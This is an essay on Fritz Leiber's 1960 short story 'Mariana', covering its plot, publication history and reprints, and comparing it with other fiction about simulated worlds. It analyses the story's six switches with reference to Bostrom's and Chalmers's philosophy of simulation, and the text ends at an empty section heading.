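# Fritz Leiber's "Mariana" (1960) and the discovery that one's world is a controllable simulation

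## The story, switch by switch, and how it reached print

"Mariana" is a science-fiction short story of about 1,900 words by the American writer Fritz Leiber, first published in the magazine *Fantastic* in February 1960. A lonely wife discovers six hidden switches in the control panel of her house, and in less than a day she uses them to get rid of the pine trees outside, then the house, her husband and the stars. The fifth switch puts her in a hospital bed, where a mechanical voice tells her that she has interrupted her "wish-fulfilment therapy" and offers her a doctor for her depression. She switches the doctor off. Back in the dark, she sees with relief that the last switch carries her own name, and the story ends.

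If the voice is telling the truth, Mariana has been living in a simulated reality, an artificial environment that its inhabitant takes for the ordinary world. She does not suspect this at the start, and Leiber gives the reader no hint of it.

Leiber (1910–1992) was the child of actors and acted when young. He wrote fantasy, horror and science fiction, often mixing them, and in the afterword to *The Best of Fritz Leiber* (1974) he called most of that book's contents "science fantasy". He took the title "Mariana" from a Tennyson poem about a deserted woman who wishes she were dead. *Fantastic*, or *Fantastic Science Fiction Stories* in full, was a small-format magazine that Cele Goldsmith edited for the publisher Ziff-Davis. Author Wars' *Fantastic Science Fiction Stories, February 1960*, an entry in an online bibliography, lists that issue at 132 pages and 35 cents. The cover illustrated a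 different story, Frank Herbert's "The Priests of Psi".

### The six switches

Mariana lives in a big villa among tall pines that she hates. Her husband, Jonathan, drives to the city every day and has told her to leave the master control panel alone while he is out, saying she would wreck anything electrical. The panel runs the air conditioning, the gravity, a three-dimensional television and a staff of robots. It has a narrow strip of blank aluminium, which she has always assumed was spare room for more switches. The strip comes loose under her fingers and falls to the rock floor of the patio, exposing a column of six little switches. Only the top one is labelled, with TREES in tiny glowing letters, and it is on.

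That evening Mariana works up the courage to tell Jonathan, who is unimpressed. He replies that of course there is a switch for the trees, since they are "radio trees". He would have had to wait twenty-five years for real pines, and they could never have taken root in solid rock. Instead, a city station broadcasts the pattern of one master pine, and a receiver at each house turns the signal into trees. She asks whether the trees turn ghostly when he drives through them. He says they look and feel as solid as the house, and a person could climb one. The station transmits "pulses of alternating matter at sixty cycles a second", and he adds that the science is over her head. (American household current alternates at sixty cycles a second, so Leiber seems to have modeled his invention on it, with matter in place of electricity.) Jonathan thinks somebody covered the switch to stop her meddling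 with the trees. He likes pines and would hate to come home to oaks one day and birches the next. Mariana had meant to tell him how she feels about the pines, but she drops the subject.

About noon the next day she switches TREES off. For a moment nothing happens, and she begins to think that Jonathan is wrong again. Then the pines waver, specks of pale green light churn across them, and they fade to a single point of light too bright to look at. Leiber compares this to switching off a television. On the sets of 1960, the picture shrank to a bright dot that lingered in the middle of the screen. The dot Mariana sees hovers, backs away and races off to the horizon. Only flat grey rock remains in every direction, with one black two-lane road across it.

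She dislikes the view almost at once. To cheer herself up, she turns the gravity down to "moon-normal", floats over the grand piano and dances with the robot maids, but it doesn't help. (*J Merril's 5th Best S-F* (2026), by the reviewer mporcius, sets the story on "some barren moon". Leiber never names the place, and a house already on a moon would probably not need a "moon-normal" setting.) About two o'clock she goes to put the trees back before Jonathan can find out. The top switch no longer has a name and won't move from "off", even when she forces it.

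Jonathan comes home, less furious than she feared, and grumbles that they will have to get a man out. When she asks about the empty landscape and the missing neighbours, he answers that she was the one who wanted to live "way out". She then tells him that the second switch now has a glowing name too, HOUSE, and that it is on, though she has not touched it.

This does alarm him. He bought the house as solid, but he might have been swindled into buying a broadcast one, perhaps relayed from another planet or solar system. He imagines fifty other rich men in identical houses, each convinced that his is unique. When Mariana objects that the house stands on rock, he calls her a dumb bunny and tells her that would only make the trick easier. He boasts that he could ordinarily spot a broadcast house in a flash, but he doesn't seem to wonder whether he himself is real.

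They go to look. "There it is," she says, jabbing out a finger to show him, and she accidentally hits the switch. This happens a few hours after the trees disappear, on the same evening that Jonathan learns they are off. The review in SF Magazines' *Year's Best S-F 5th Annual Edition, edited by Judith Merril, 1960* puts it a day later and omits the accident, which makes Mariana sound much more reckless than she is at this point. After another short delay, a white churning runs over the ceiling, the walls and furniture swell and bubble, and the couple are standing on bare rock. The control panel has gone with the house. In its place is a thin rod rising from the stone, topped by a small block with the six switches. A second bright point hangs where the master bedroom was. Mariana throws her weight against the HOUSE switch, but it has lost its label and locked in the "off" position.

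As the bright point shoots away, its last flash lights up Jonathan's face. He comes at her, screaming, with his hands raised like claws. She backs off and realises that the block has snapped free and is in her hands. The third switch is now labelled JONATHAN, and she flips it. His fingers, already digging into her shoulders, turn to something like foam rubber and then to air. His face and grey flannel suit seethe with colour, melt and run. He too leaves a bright point, smaller than the one from the house but much closer, and when she can see again only its after-image remains. Mariana does not try to bring her husband back. Leiber does not mention whether this switch was on when she found it, though it must have been.

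The fourth switch is STARS. She leaves it alone until her wristwatch shows it is almost dawn. By then she is thoroughly chilled and decides to use it. She is reluctant because the stars wheeling slowly overhead are "the last sign of orderly reality", but she can think of no other move. She wonders whether the fifth label will be ROCKS or AIR, and stops herself before finishing a third guess. When she switches off the stars, the Milky Way churns and its stars dart about like midges. Soon only one is left, brighter than Sirius or Venus, until it jerks back and vanishes into the distance. Again she does not try to reverse the switch.

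Every switch so far has started on, and turning it off has taken something away. The fifth, DOCTOR, is already off when its name lights up, and the sight of it fills her with a terror she cannot explain. She puts the block down on the rock and backs only a dozen yards away, because without stars the glowing label is one of the few things she can see. She huddles there and waits for morning while the air gets colder. When she next reads her watch, the sun should have risen two hours earlier, but it hasn't. She remembers learning in third grade that the sun is just another star, which means she switched it off with the others.

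So she goes back and turns DOCTOR on. This time there is no churning light or bright point. The rock under her softens and smells fresh, laps up over her legs and slowly turns white, and she is sitting up in a hospital bed in a small blue room. A sweet, mechanical voice from the wall says, "You have interrupted the wish-fulfilment therapy by your own decision." If she now recognises her "sick depression" and will accept help, the doctor will come to her. If not, she is free to return to the therapy and pursue it "to its ultimate conclusion".

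Mariana does not answer. She looks down and sees that she is still holding the block of switches, and the fifth still reads DOCTOR. (The SF Magazines retelling puts the switch on a pedestal beside her, which loses the scene's oddest detail, that she has carried the block out of the vanished world and into the hospital.) The voice takes her silence for consent and says the doctor will be with her immediately. The terror returns, and she switches the doctor off.

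This time the switch works in both directions. DOCTOR took her out of the dark, and now it puts her back. The rocks are much colder than before, and snow is falling on her face. She lifts the block. To her "unutterable relief", the sixth and last switch now has its glowing name, MARIANA, which is also the last word of the story.

Leiber stops there, when she has only read the label. He does not show her pressing the switch or mention whether it is on or off. SF Magazines describes her turning it off and objects that no therapy programme would let a patient kill herself, but Leiber did not write that scene. The mistake is easy to make, because her relief makes it hard to imagine her doing anything else. The pace may also mislead readers. mporcius spreads the switches over "a few days", but Mariana turns the trees off at noon and has reached and left the hospital by the middle of the next morning.

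### How Leiber wrote it

Fourteen years later, in the afterword to *The Best of Fritz Leiber*, Leiber recalled that "Mariana" was one of those stories that "seemed to write itself". He had just labored word by word over four stories for an issue of *Fantastic* that carried only his fiction. The last of them was so difficult that he could finish it only by writing backwards, scene by scene, from the end to the middle.

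That was the November 1959 issue, three months before "Mariana" appeared. The contents page of *Fantastic* (1959) carries the line "All Stories by Fritz Leiber" and lists five, not four: the novella "Lean Times in Lankhmar", the novelet "Tranquility, Or Else!" and the short stories "The Reward", "The Mind Spider" and "The Improper Authorities". Perhaps he had already finished one of them, or miscounted after so many years. Either way, "Mariana" came straight after the heaviest stretch of work he had done for Goldsmith, and she bought it for the same magazine.

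In the afterword, Leiber also attributed his strongly visual writing to his theatrical upbringing. He said he visualised most of his stories and set many of them on an imaginary stage, sometimes with a single set. His example is the novel *The Big Time*, but the description also suits "Mariana" well. All the action before the hospital takes place on one spot, with two people, while the scenery disappears around them.

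### Reprints and translations

The story was reprinted within months. Judith Merril, a novelist and short-story writer who had edited a yearly anthology since 1956, chose it for *The 5th Annual of the Year's Best S-F*. According to Author Wars' *The 5th Annual of the Year's Best S-F*, Simon & Schuster published the book in September 1960, and Merril prefaced each story with a few paragraphs about its author. Her preface to "Mariana" seems to have followed that pattern. According to mporcius, she enthused about another work of Leiber's, "The Silver Eggheads", and mentioned that he was then writing the *Buck Rogers* comic strip. mporcius also attributes to her a theory that the year's good stories dealt with what it means to be human, which would have suited "Mariana", whose heroine ends up holding a switch for herself.

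The science-fiction novelist Alfred Bester reviewed the anthology in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in February 1961. According to SF Magazines, he found Merril's prefaces gossipy and out of place but liked the selection, and he described Leiber's story only as "deadly". He meant this as praise, since the word appears in a list of stories he singled out for notice. Merril reprinted the story in *SF: The Best of the Best* (1967), which she drew entirely from her first five annuals. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Judith Merril* lists a second Leiber story in the same book, "Space-Time for Springers", and shows him tied with J. G. Ballard as the author she reprinted most.

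The story appeared in two more books in 1974. Doubleday's *The Best of Fritz Leiber* collects twenty-two stories that he considered his best of this kind, and *Science Fact/Fiction* is a school anthology from the textbook publisher Scott, Foresman. Schlock Value's *Mariana*, a blogger's 2022 review, is based on the copy in the school anthology, so at least some American pupils must have encountered the story in class.

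In 1991, Isaac Asimov and Martin H. Greenberg included "Mariana" in the 1960 volume of their long retrospective series of year-by-year anthologies. Merril's annual consisted mostly of stories from 1959, but James Wallace Harris complains in Classics of Science Fiction's *The Year's Best S-F* (2021) that she let in four from 1960. "Mariana" was one of the four, so it appears in "best of" anthologies for what look like two different years.

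The story appeared in French in a Leiber collection, *Les lubies lunatiques de Fritz Leiber* (1980), and in Italian in *Le grandi storie della fantascienza: 1960* (1992), which, to judge by its title, is the Asimov and Greenberg volume in translation. Author Wars' *Mariana* lists the French version under the original title, and a separate Author Wars entry does the same for the Italian. BookBrainz's *Mariana*, in a volunteer-run book database, gives the German title as "Wunscherfüllung" and lists a bilingual paperback of science-fiction stories from August 1993. The word means "wish-fulfilment" and is also Freud's term for what dreams do. In the English text, the phrase first appears near the end, when the voice in the hospital wall uses it, but German readers see it in the title.

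## What kind of artificial world the story describes, and how early it is

Readers of the German version can guess from its title that something is wrong with Mariana's world. It is harder to tell what that world consists of, because Leiber leaves the reader to fit together two explanations, one from Jonathan about broadcast matter and one from the voice in the hospital wall about therapy.

The term "simulated reality" covers both, since it depends on what the inhabitant believes and not on the equipment. The makers can use plywood or a computer. (People who put on a virtual-reality headset usually know perfectly well that they are wearing one, so most virtual reality isn't simulated reality in this sense.) There are at least four ways to make such a world:

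- Stage it with real objects. In the film *The Truman Show* (1998), a man grows up in an enormous television studio, and his family and friends are actors.
- Project matter. A machine produces solid things that last only while it is running. The inhabitant's own body is real and stands among them.
- Feed experiences to a living brain. The body lies somewhere else while wires, drugs or goggles supply what the person sees and feels, as in *The Matrix* (1999).
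- Simulate the minds as well. The inhabitants have no bodies anywhere else, and the machine that produces their streets also produces their thoughts.

A simulation is impure if someone feeds it to a living brain, so that its inhabitant has a brain and body outside it. It is pure if the inhabitants' minds are simulated too. Only a person in an impure simulation can leave by waking up, because a person in a pure one has no body outside it. Writers also combine the two methods. A patient with a real brain might share an impure simulation with neighbours who exist only inside it.

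### Testing "Mariana" against the four

Staging is the easiest explanation to rule out. A set designer could fake a sky, and perhaps even the cold, but an actor could not make his fingers turn to air while gripping someone by the shoulders.

For most of the story, Mariana's world seems to be made of projected matter. Jonathan describes this technology, and the things Mariana switches off before the hospital all vanish much as the radio trees do. A radio house isn't much harder to accept than a radio pine, and Jonathan suggests the idea himself. mporcius goes further and calls both the house and the husband "matter projections".

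But only Jonathan says that the matter is broadcast, and he turns out to have a switch too. If he belongs to the artificial world, his physics may as well. The stars are also hard to explain this way, since broadcasting the Milky Way and the sun would be much harder for a city station than broadcasting copies of a pine tree. When the rock finally changes, it does so differently from the trees. Mariana feels it soften and smells it before it turns white, much as someone waking up feels and smells clean sheets before seeing them.

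One version of the projection reading is still possible, in which the hospital projects solid surroundings around a patient who is physically in the room. Science fiction already had such a room in Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950). As the literary scholar Svante Lovén describes it in *Even Better than the Real Thing* (2001), a nursery turns two children's thoughts into three-dimensional scenery all around them. The family has installed it as therapy for the children's neuroses, and at the end its lions become real enough to eat the parents. But Mariana's hospital room is small, and her world includes a road so long that Jonathan's car, at top speed, seems at first to hang motionless in the distance. A room could create that impression with tricks of perspective, but it seems simpler to suppose that she never left the bed.

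That makes her world an impure simulation, and the hospital scene supports this reading better than any other. The voice addresses her as a patient who is free to go back to her therapy, and she does so at the flick of a switch, without getting up. Leiber never explains how the therapy produces a world or who designed hers. He mentions no helmet, wire, needle, drug or computer. The only machinery in the room is the block of switches in her hands and whatever produces the voice, so hypnosis would fit the scene about as well as electronics.

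Later readers have filled the gap with technology from their own time. SF Magazines writes of Mariana's "virtual reality", and mporcius classes the story as "holo helmet" dream therapy, though Mariana wears no helmet. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Virtual Reality* says the phrase probably dates from around 1981. In ordinary usage, according to the entry, it means a computer-generated scenario that seems real and responds to the user, but nobody can show that Mariana's world is computer-generated. The entry also uses the phrase more broadly for any secondary reality that a character ends up in and can interact with. "Mariana" fits this broader meaning, as does *Through the Looking-Glass*, which the entry also lists.

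The remaining possibility is that Mariana herself is artificial. mporcius raises it as a question, because the last switch bears her name and the story implies that it would kill her. The question is reasonable, since her name comes at the bottom of a column that began with TREES and includes her husband. But the column also includes DOCTOR, and the doctor is supposed to belong to the hospital, outside the therapy, so a label doesn't prove that the thing it names is artificial. mporcius also sees that it would be hard to explain why anyone would spend resources on treating a construct, or how a construct would become depressed. The reviewer suggests that her illness might be something like a bug in her program, but Leiber gives no hint of a program. Her memory of third grade can't settle the matter, since anyone able to build a mind could presumably give it childhood memories.

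Jonathan is a better candidate for a simulated mind. He reasons about swindles, takes offence and has opinions about birches until a switch removes him. He could be a conscious being who exists only in the therapy, or a puppet that says suitable things. The story fits either reading, and both are possible in an impure simulation. If the voice in the wall is telling the truth, Mariana is probably a real patient in a world that someone is feeding to her.

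### False worlds before and after 1960

The general subject of "Mariana", an artificial world, was not new in 1960. Lovén begins his survey in 1884 with J. K. Huysmans's novel *Against Nature*, whose hero simulates a sea voyage at home, with clockwork fish swimming past the portholes. In "The City of the Living Dead" (1930), by Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt, surgeons irreversibly replace people's senses with metal nerves and play them recorded adventures. Earlier stories had also used false worlds in psychotherapy, including "The Veldt" and Peter Phillips's "Dreams Are Sacred" (1948), which SF Encyclopedia counts as a classic of the kind of story in which one person enters another's mind, typically to treat it.

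Lovén finds that artificial worlds became newly urgent for American science-fiction writers in the 1950s, when television was arriving in people's homes. "Mariana" fits this account closely, since its radio trees work much like television. Jonathan compares the cover over the tree switch to the one that keeps Mariana away from the fine controls on the television set.

Six other stories help show what Leiber did and did not add. The oldest is Stanley G. Weinbaum's *Pygmalion's Spectacles* (1935), in which a businessman named Dan Burke meets Ludwig, a professor who has invented a kind of film that plays through liquid-filled goggles and adds taste and smell to sight and sound. The viewer's own mind supplies touch if the story holds his interest. Burke knows that he is sitting in a hotel room. At first he grips the arms of his chair and can feel thin carpet where he sees moss. Later, in love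 with a girl called Galatea, he reaches for the chair and can't find it.

Burke then reasons that if Galatea can speak his name, the world must be more than a recording. She tries, turns pale and tells him that a law forbids it. Burke learns the real reason months later. Ludwig had filmed the story in advance with his niece as Galatea and fruit made of rubber. He played Burke's part himself, walking about with the camera strapped to his head and speaking the lines. He left one gap in the soundtrack for the viewer to say his name, so Galatea had no way of knowing what it would be. Ludwig had promised Burke a story in which "you speak to the shadows, and the shadows reply", but nothing Burke did could have changed the story.

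*"Pygmalion's Spectacles," Probably the First Comprehensive and Specific Fictional Model*, an entry in the online chronology History of Information, credits Weinbaum with what is probably the first such model of virtual reality. The "probably" is justified, because Ludwig's film may not qualify as virtual reality. SF Encyclopedia treats interaction as essential, so it says the "feelies" in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), films that work on all the senses, lack virtual reality's basic element. Ludwig's film would fail the same test. Manning and Pratt had also published their story about metal nerves five years before Weinbaum's.

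Burke chose to put the goggles on, but the man in Robert Heinlein's "They" (1941) had no such choice. He is in a mental institution and believes that other beings have built the rest of the universe to deceive him. He argues the point with his psychiatrist and looks for a way to prove it. On the last page the reader learns that he is right and that a being called the Glaroon is behind the deception, but he never finds out. Unlike him, Mariana has a means of testing her world, in her own patio, but she has no suspicion that it is artificial.

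Philip K. Dick's "The Trouble with Bubbles" (1953) does have controls, but only people outside the artificial world can use them. Customers buy a plastic bubble called a Worldcraft and raise a whole universe in it, setting the conditions until beings much like humans live there. After the winner of a contest smashes her bubble, Nathan Hull campaigns to ban the making of new ones. Then an earthquake wrecks a tunnel he is about to drive through, which suggests that his own world is somebody's Worldcraft. These are small universes with living inhabitants, so "simulation" may not be the right word for them.

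Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World" (1955) comes closest to mporcius's idea about Mariana. Guy Burckhardt wakes from a nightmare every morning and finds that it is 15 June. One evening he goes down to his cellar because a fuse has blown, and discovers that someone has removed parts of the cellar and crudely rebuilt them. He falls asleep there and misses the nightly erasure of his memory. He eventually learns that an explosion killed everyone in town, himself included. An advertising man named Dorchin has copied the dead into miniature robots and put them in a model town on a tabletop to test sales campaigns on them. Pohl therefore combines a staged world with artificial minds. Burckhardt learns more about his situation than Mariana does about hers, but Dorchin picks him up and sends him for repair, and he wakes on 15 June again.

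Will Mohler's "Plenitude" is a useful comparison for "Mariana". *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* published it under the name Will Worthington in November 1959, three months before Leiber's story, and Merril reprinted both in the same annual. According to SF Magazines, a father takes his twelve-year-old son into a ruined city, where they find people floating in fluid-filled bubbles, with tubes in their veins and wires running to metal caps on their heads. Mohler describes the apparatus that Leiber omits, but only from the outside. The father doubts that the sleepers experience anything as definite as music or a drink of water, so it isn't clear that they have a world at all. When a robot guard arrives, the father destroys it and then slashes the bubbles open with a corn-knife.

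The sixth, Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), most resembles the modern idea. A company builds a computer model of a city, with conscious inhabitants, to do market research without opinion polls. One of its scientists dies mysteriously, a colleague vanishes, and the hero, Douglas Hall, gradually realises that his own world is probably a simulation too. The novel describes a pure simulation made by computer, but nothing in "Mariana" shows that its world is purely simulated or made by computer. SF Encyclopedia calls the novel a "good early example". By that standard a story from 1960 is also early, though it has many predecessors.

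| Work | How the world is made | Who runs it | How the hero finds out | Can the hero change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pygmalion's Spectacles" (1935) | A recording played through goggles | A professor | Knows from the start, then half forgets | No |
| "They" (1941) | Other beings build it around him, by unexplained means | The Glaroon | Suspects it but never gets proof | No |
| "The Trouble with Bubbles" (1953) | A living universe in a plastic bubble | The bubble's owner | An earthquake hints at it | Not from inside |
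| "The Tunnel under the World" (1955) | A tabletop town of robots with dead people's memories | An advertising man | A rebuilt cellar, then a robot tells him | No |
| "Plenitude" (1959) | Wires to the brains of people in tanks | Unclear; robots stand guard | Sees the sleepers from outside | Yes, with a knife, from outside |
| "Mariana" (1960) | Unexplained; probably fed to a patient | A hospital, if the voice is honest | Works the switches, then a voice tells her | Yes, from inside, by removing things |
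| *Simulacron-3* (1964) | A computer, minds included | Operators in a world above | A death and a disappearance | Only the model city below his own |

Leiber's story differs from the others in the last column, because none of the other six heroes has a labelled control inside the false world that he can work himself. The controls for Hull's bubbles are on the outside, and the simulator Hall works on governs a city other than his own.

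Mariana's switches were less of a break with earlier fiction than Lovén's account might suggest. He writes that the machines in the older dystopias let people "look, listen, smell and feel, but not act", but he is describing a line of stories about passive consumers. Other writers had already gone further. In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), bored citizens plug themselves into adventures and take part in them. In Dick's *Eye in the Sky* (1957), one character after another imposes a private reality on the rest. The children in "The Veldt" change their surroundings by thinking, although they know they are in a nursery.

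Leiber's contribution is fairly narrow. He combined an inhabitant who doesn't know her world is false with named switches for its parts. "Mariana" isn't necessarily the first story to do this, and its resemblance to later ones, such as Dick's "The Electric Ant" (1969), is no evidence of influence. The arrangement is still odd and memorable, particularly because the switches are so ordinary. Mariana finds them in her own house, between the controls for the air conditioning and those for the gravity.

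## What the switches show about the world and who controls it

Leiber never shows Mariana working out what the switches mean, but readers will probably do it for her. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The trees vanish when she throws the switch.
2. If something vanishes at the throw of a switch, then whatever the switch controls was producing it.
3. Something produced in that way isn't real.
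4. So the trees were never real, and by the same reasoning neither was Jonathan.

The trees' disappearance is hard to dispute, because Mariana watches them go and Jonathan grumbles that evening about having to eat supper looking at rocks. Four switches in a row do what their labels suggest, which rules out coincidence. The evidence for the general claims about production and reality is much weaker.

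### Producing, destroying and disconnecting

A switch can make a thing disappear without ever having produced it. A demolition crew's button can bring down a tower that it never projected, and hanging up a phone cuts off the voice of someone who still exists. Mariana's switches might likewise destroy things or cut her off from them.

The best explanation for the trees is still that they are produced, since the way they go out fits Jonathan's account of a broadcast. The house goes out in much the same way, though Jonathan only suspected that it was a broadcast too.

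The stars are better evidence that something is wrong with the whole world. The nearest star other than the sun is more than four light years away, so if the switch had destroyed the stars, Mariana would have seen them as usual for years. Instead, the Milky Way starts to churn that night. The switch must act on something much closer, such as a picture of the sky or Mariana's own senses. A picture would be easy to supply, because a simulator only has to get right what the inhabitants can observe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), where he observes that a simulator can represent distant astronomical objects in highly compressed form.

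Jonathan is the hardest case. He dissolves much as the house does and leaves the same kind of bright point, which suggests that the same machinery produced what Mariana saw of him, though not necessarily all of him. He could be another patient who shared her simulation, and the switch might only have disconnected him. David Chalmers, in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), calls this a "multi-vat matrix", a simulated world in which the people one meets have minds outside it. In that case Jonathan may be awake in a hospital bed of his own. Or he may have been a conscious mind that existed only inside the simulation, in which case Mariana killed him when she used the switch.

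The inference works best if he had no mind at all. Bostrom considers "me-simulations", which simulate only one mind fully. Everyone else is a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough that the one complete person doesn't notice anything suspicious. If Mariana has a brain outside her world, she isn't in a me-simulation in Bostrom's sense, but shadow-people could still surround her. Her world does look like a minimal simulation of this sort, with a husband who is away all day, no neighbours and an empty road.

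Bostrom isn't sure that shadow-people would take much less computing power to simulate than real people, or that anything could behave exactly like a human being without having conscious experience. The doubt about behaviour matters less here, because Jonathan only has to seem human over supper to a wife who is nervous about asking him questions.

Bostrom also argues that nobody should believe they are in a me-simulation unless such simulations vastly outnumber complete ones. A simulation of all human history would contain about 100 billion people, so most simulated people would be in me-simulations only if there were about 100 billion of them for each complete one. This argument applies to somebody with no particular evidence, whereas Mariana has a switch labelled JONATHAN. Even so, the switch shows only that she could remove him, not whether he was conscious.

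### Whether a switchable pine can be real

Chalmers argues that somebody who has always lived in a computer simulation is right about most things, including that there are trees, though many people would say that pines produced by a machine aren't real. If physicists discovered that atoms consist of bits, and that a being outside our space and time created them, we would be surprised, but we wouldn't conclude that there are no trees. Chalmers thinks that learning one has always lived in a simulation amounts to learning these two things, plus that one's mind is somewhere outside physical space. The trees would still exist and would consist of bits. In his *Précis of Reality+*, he explains that the truth of our ordinary beliefs about the world depends mainly on its causal structure, meaning how things in it affect one another, and a simulation can have roughly the same structure as the world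 it copies.

Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022), a book-length defence of this view, sets out five tests of whether something is real. The pines do quite well on them:

| Test | Do the pines pass? |
|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes. Mariana can see them and could measure them. |
| Can it affect other things? | Yes. They hide the landscape and would hold up a climber. |
| Is it independent of anyone's mind? | Probably. Hating them doesn't make them go away. |
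| Is it roughly as people believe it to be? | No. Mariana takes them for ordinary trees, then for broadcast matter. |
| Is it a genuine example of its kind? | No. Nobody planted them and they have never grown. |

Three out of five is lower than the score Chalmers gives either of his main examples. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), a podcast interview, he gives five to the objects in a lifelong simulation and four to the objects that people see through a virtual-reality headset. The headset user normally knows that a virtual sofa is virtual, so it doesn't deceive her. A lifelong inhabitant isn't deceived either, because her word "sofa" has only ever referred to simulated ones.

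Mariana probably has neither excuse. If the voice is right, she is a patient who had a life before the therapy and learned what a tree was outside it. Chalmers discusses a similar case, in which someone puts him into a simulation of a Las Vegas casino without his noticing. He would still be right that he was born in Sydney, but he would be wrong to think he was in Las Vegas, since he means the city he knew about before. (If somebody had created Mariana recently, complete with memories, he would reverse the verdict. She would then be mostly right about her present surroundings and wrong about third grade.)

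The pines might not pass the test of genuineness even if Mariana had lived in the simulation all her life. People in her world distinguish radio trees from trees that take twenty-five years to grow, so a radio pine is an imitation by their standards.

The philosopher Steffen Koch thinks, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, that even passing four of the five tests isn't enough. In his counterexample, two friends dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out scenes from *The Lord of the Rings*. The friends exist, affect things, don't depend on a bystander's mind, and fool hardly anyone. They fail only the test of genuineness, yet Gandalf's rescue of Frodo is obviously fictional. Koch concludes that the objects in temporary virtual worlds are fictions too. A virtual can of Coke has real computer code behind it, just as Gandalf has a real man under the costume, but the code counts as a Coke only within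 the fiction. Koch grants for the sake of argument that Chalmers is right about permanent simulations. Mariana's therapy is presumably temporary, so Koch would count her pines as fictional.

This disagreement matters less for the pines than it might seem, because both philosophers would deny that the trees are genuine pines and accept that something real is causing what Mariana sees. "The trees were never real" is true if it means that they were never pine trees, but not if it means that nothing was there.

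This answer doesn't work for Jonathan. Chalmers thinks that a word like "friend" can't change its meaning between worlds as easily as "hair" can. An inhabitant of a simulation may only ever have meant simulated hair by "hair", but a simulated friend has to be conscious to be a friend. The same is presumably true of "husband". However solid Jonathan felt, Mariana was wrong to think he was her husband if he had no mind.

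### The hospital has a switch too

If everything that vanishes at a switch is artificial, then so is the hospital, because the bed, the blue walls and the voice all vanish when Mariana turns DOCTOR off. But the voice is the reader's only source for the claim that she was in therapy. The reader can believe it only by giving up the rule about switches, since keeping the rule means distrusting the voice, which leaves little reason to think there was any therapy.

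The simplest way to believe the voice is to treat the hospital as the real world and the block as a bedside control, like a nurse call button. On this reading, Mariana has been holding it all along. The therapy has worked it into her surroundings, first as part of the control panel and then as a block on a rod, as a sleeper may work the sound of an alarm clock into a dream. This would explain why the block is still in her hands when she wakes, why DOCTOR is the only switch she finds off (nobody has called the doctor yet), and why that switch works in both directions. Unlike the trees, the house, Jonathan and the stars, the hospital doesn't churn or leave a bright point when she turns it off.

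Alternatively, the hospital may be another level, a reality that somebody produces from within a further one. The therapy could include a scene in which the patient seems to wake up. The DOCTOR switch is in the same column as the switches for four things that were probably artificial, and its label glows like theirs. The hospital also grows out of the rock under Mariana, as if made of the same material, and no human being appears in it.

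Extra levels of simulation are possible in principle. Bostrom compares them to virtual machines, simulated computers that can run inside one another to any depth. He adds that people who run simulations of their ancestors would have to suspect that they were simulated themselves. His main argument against a great many levels is the amount of computing they would need, all of which the computers at the bottom would have to do. That is a serious objection if each level contains a civilisation, but one small room with a voice in the wall would need almost no extra computing.

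The bedside control seems slightly more likely, because it explains why DOCTOR behaves differently from the other switches. Mariana's waking up there adds no support, because a machine that can simulate a starry night could also simulate waking up in a clean bed. Chalmers makes this point about Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, who takes a red pill and wakes to hear that his old life was a simulation. Neo could reasonably wonder whether his old life was real and the pill only knocked him out long enough for somebody to connect him to a more exciting simulated world.

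Chalmers thinks that people could confirm that they were in a virtual world, for instance if its makers appeared and showed them how it worked, but could never confirm that they weren't in one, because any evidence they found could be simulated. The same limit applies to Mariana's evidence. The switches give her good reason to think that the villa was artificial, but nothing she could find in the blue room, or learn by meeting the doctor, would prove that the room wasn't artificial too.

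### Six switches in a fixed order

Mariana can switch off the stars, but she is working down a list someone else made. Each new label appears only after she has used the switch above it, so she can't choose to lose Jonathan and keep the house, and she can't find out what comes next until she has given something up. She never tries an unlabeled switch, so we don't know whether one would work. She can't undo TREES or HOUSE. JONATHAN and STARS might have been reversible, as DOCTOR is, but she never tries to switch them back.

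Mariana makes little use even of the choice she has. The trees are the only thing she switches off because she wants to be rid of them. She could stop at any point, but each switch leaves her worse off if she does. When the house goes, she also loses the ordinary control panel, which let her adjust things such as gravity without abolishing them. The rock, the air and the cold have no switches of their own.

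Jonathan's theory that somebody wanted to keep Mariana away from the trees doesn't explain why there are six switches in the column, including one for Jonathan himself. If the voice is honest, the hospital most likely designed the switches. The voice attributes the interruption to her "own decision", so the hospital apparently accepts the switches, or at least DOCTOR, as a legitimate way out. But behind a blank strip of aluminium and below four other switches is a strange place to put an exit. Perhaps Mariana's own mind supplied the list, which would explain why it begins with the trees she hates.

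Whoever is in charge doesn't try to stop Mariana. Bostrom points out that a simulator could edit the brain of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Neither happens when the strip falls off. Either the people running her world want her to find the switches, or they aren't watching very closely.

Philip K. Dick gave the hero of "The Electric Ant" (1969) much freer control than Mariana has. After a flying-car crash, Garson Poole learns that he is a robot with a reel of punched tape running through his chest. Personal Anthology's *‘The Electric Ant’ by Philip K Dick* (2021) explains that an object appears in his perception whenever a hole in the tape passes a reader. The website Philip K. Dick Fans describes him blocking some of the holes to try to escape his programming, which is roughly the kind of change Mariana can make. But he can also punch new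 holes. According to Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of Philip K. Dick’s ‘The Electric Ant’* (2024), he does this to make ducks appear in the room, and a woman named Sarah Benton sees them too. The tape then runs too fast and the overload kills him. Soon afterwards, Sarah notices that her hands are turning transparent and that she can't feel anything.

A Personal Anthology calls the tape the source of Poole's world, "or more accurately limiting factor". If it only limits what he perceives, it may be keeping him from noticing real things around him. Mariana's switches could work the same way, shutting the stars out of her mind while they go on shining. This reading is hard to apply to Poole, because a tape that affected only his perception shouldn't have shown Sarah any ducks or made her fade. She is in something like Jonathan's position, but Dick stays with her as she starts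 to disappear, while Leiber shows Jonathan's end only through Mariana's eyes.

Mariana has no equivalent of the hole punch, so she can't add new things to her world. None of her six switches could create the birches Jonathan worries about coming home to. Only DOCTOR brings her anything, and if the voice is telling the truth, the hospital already existed.

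## The therapy, the depression and the last switch

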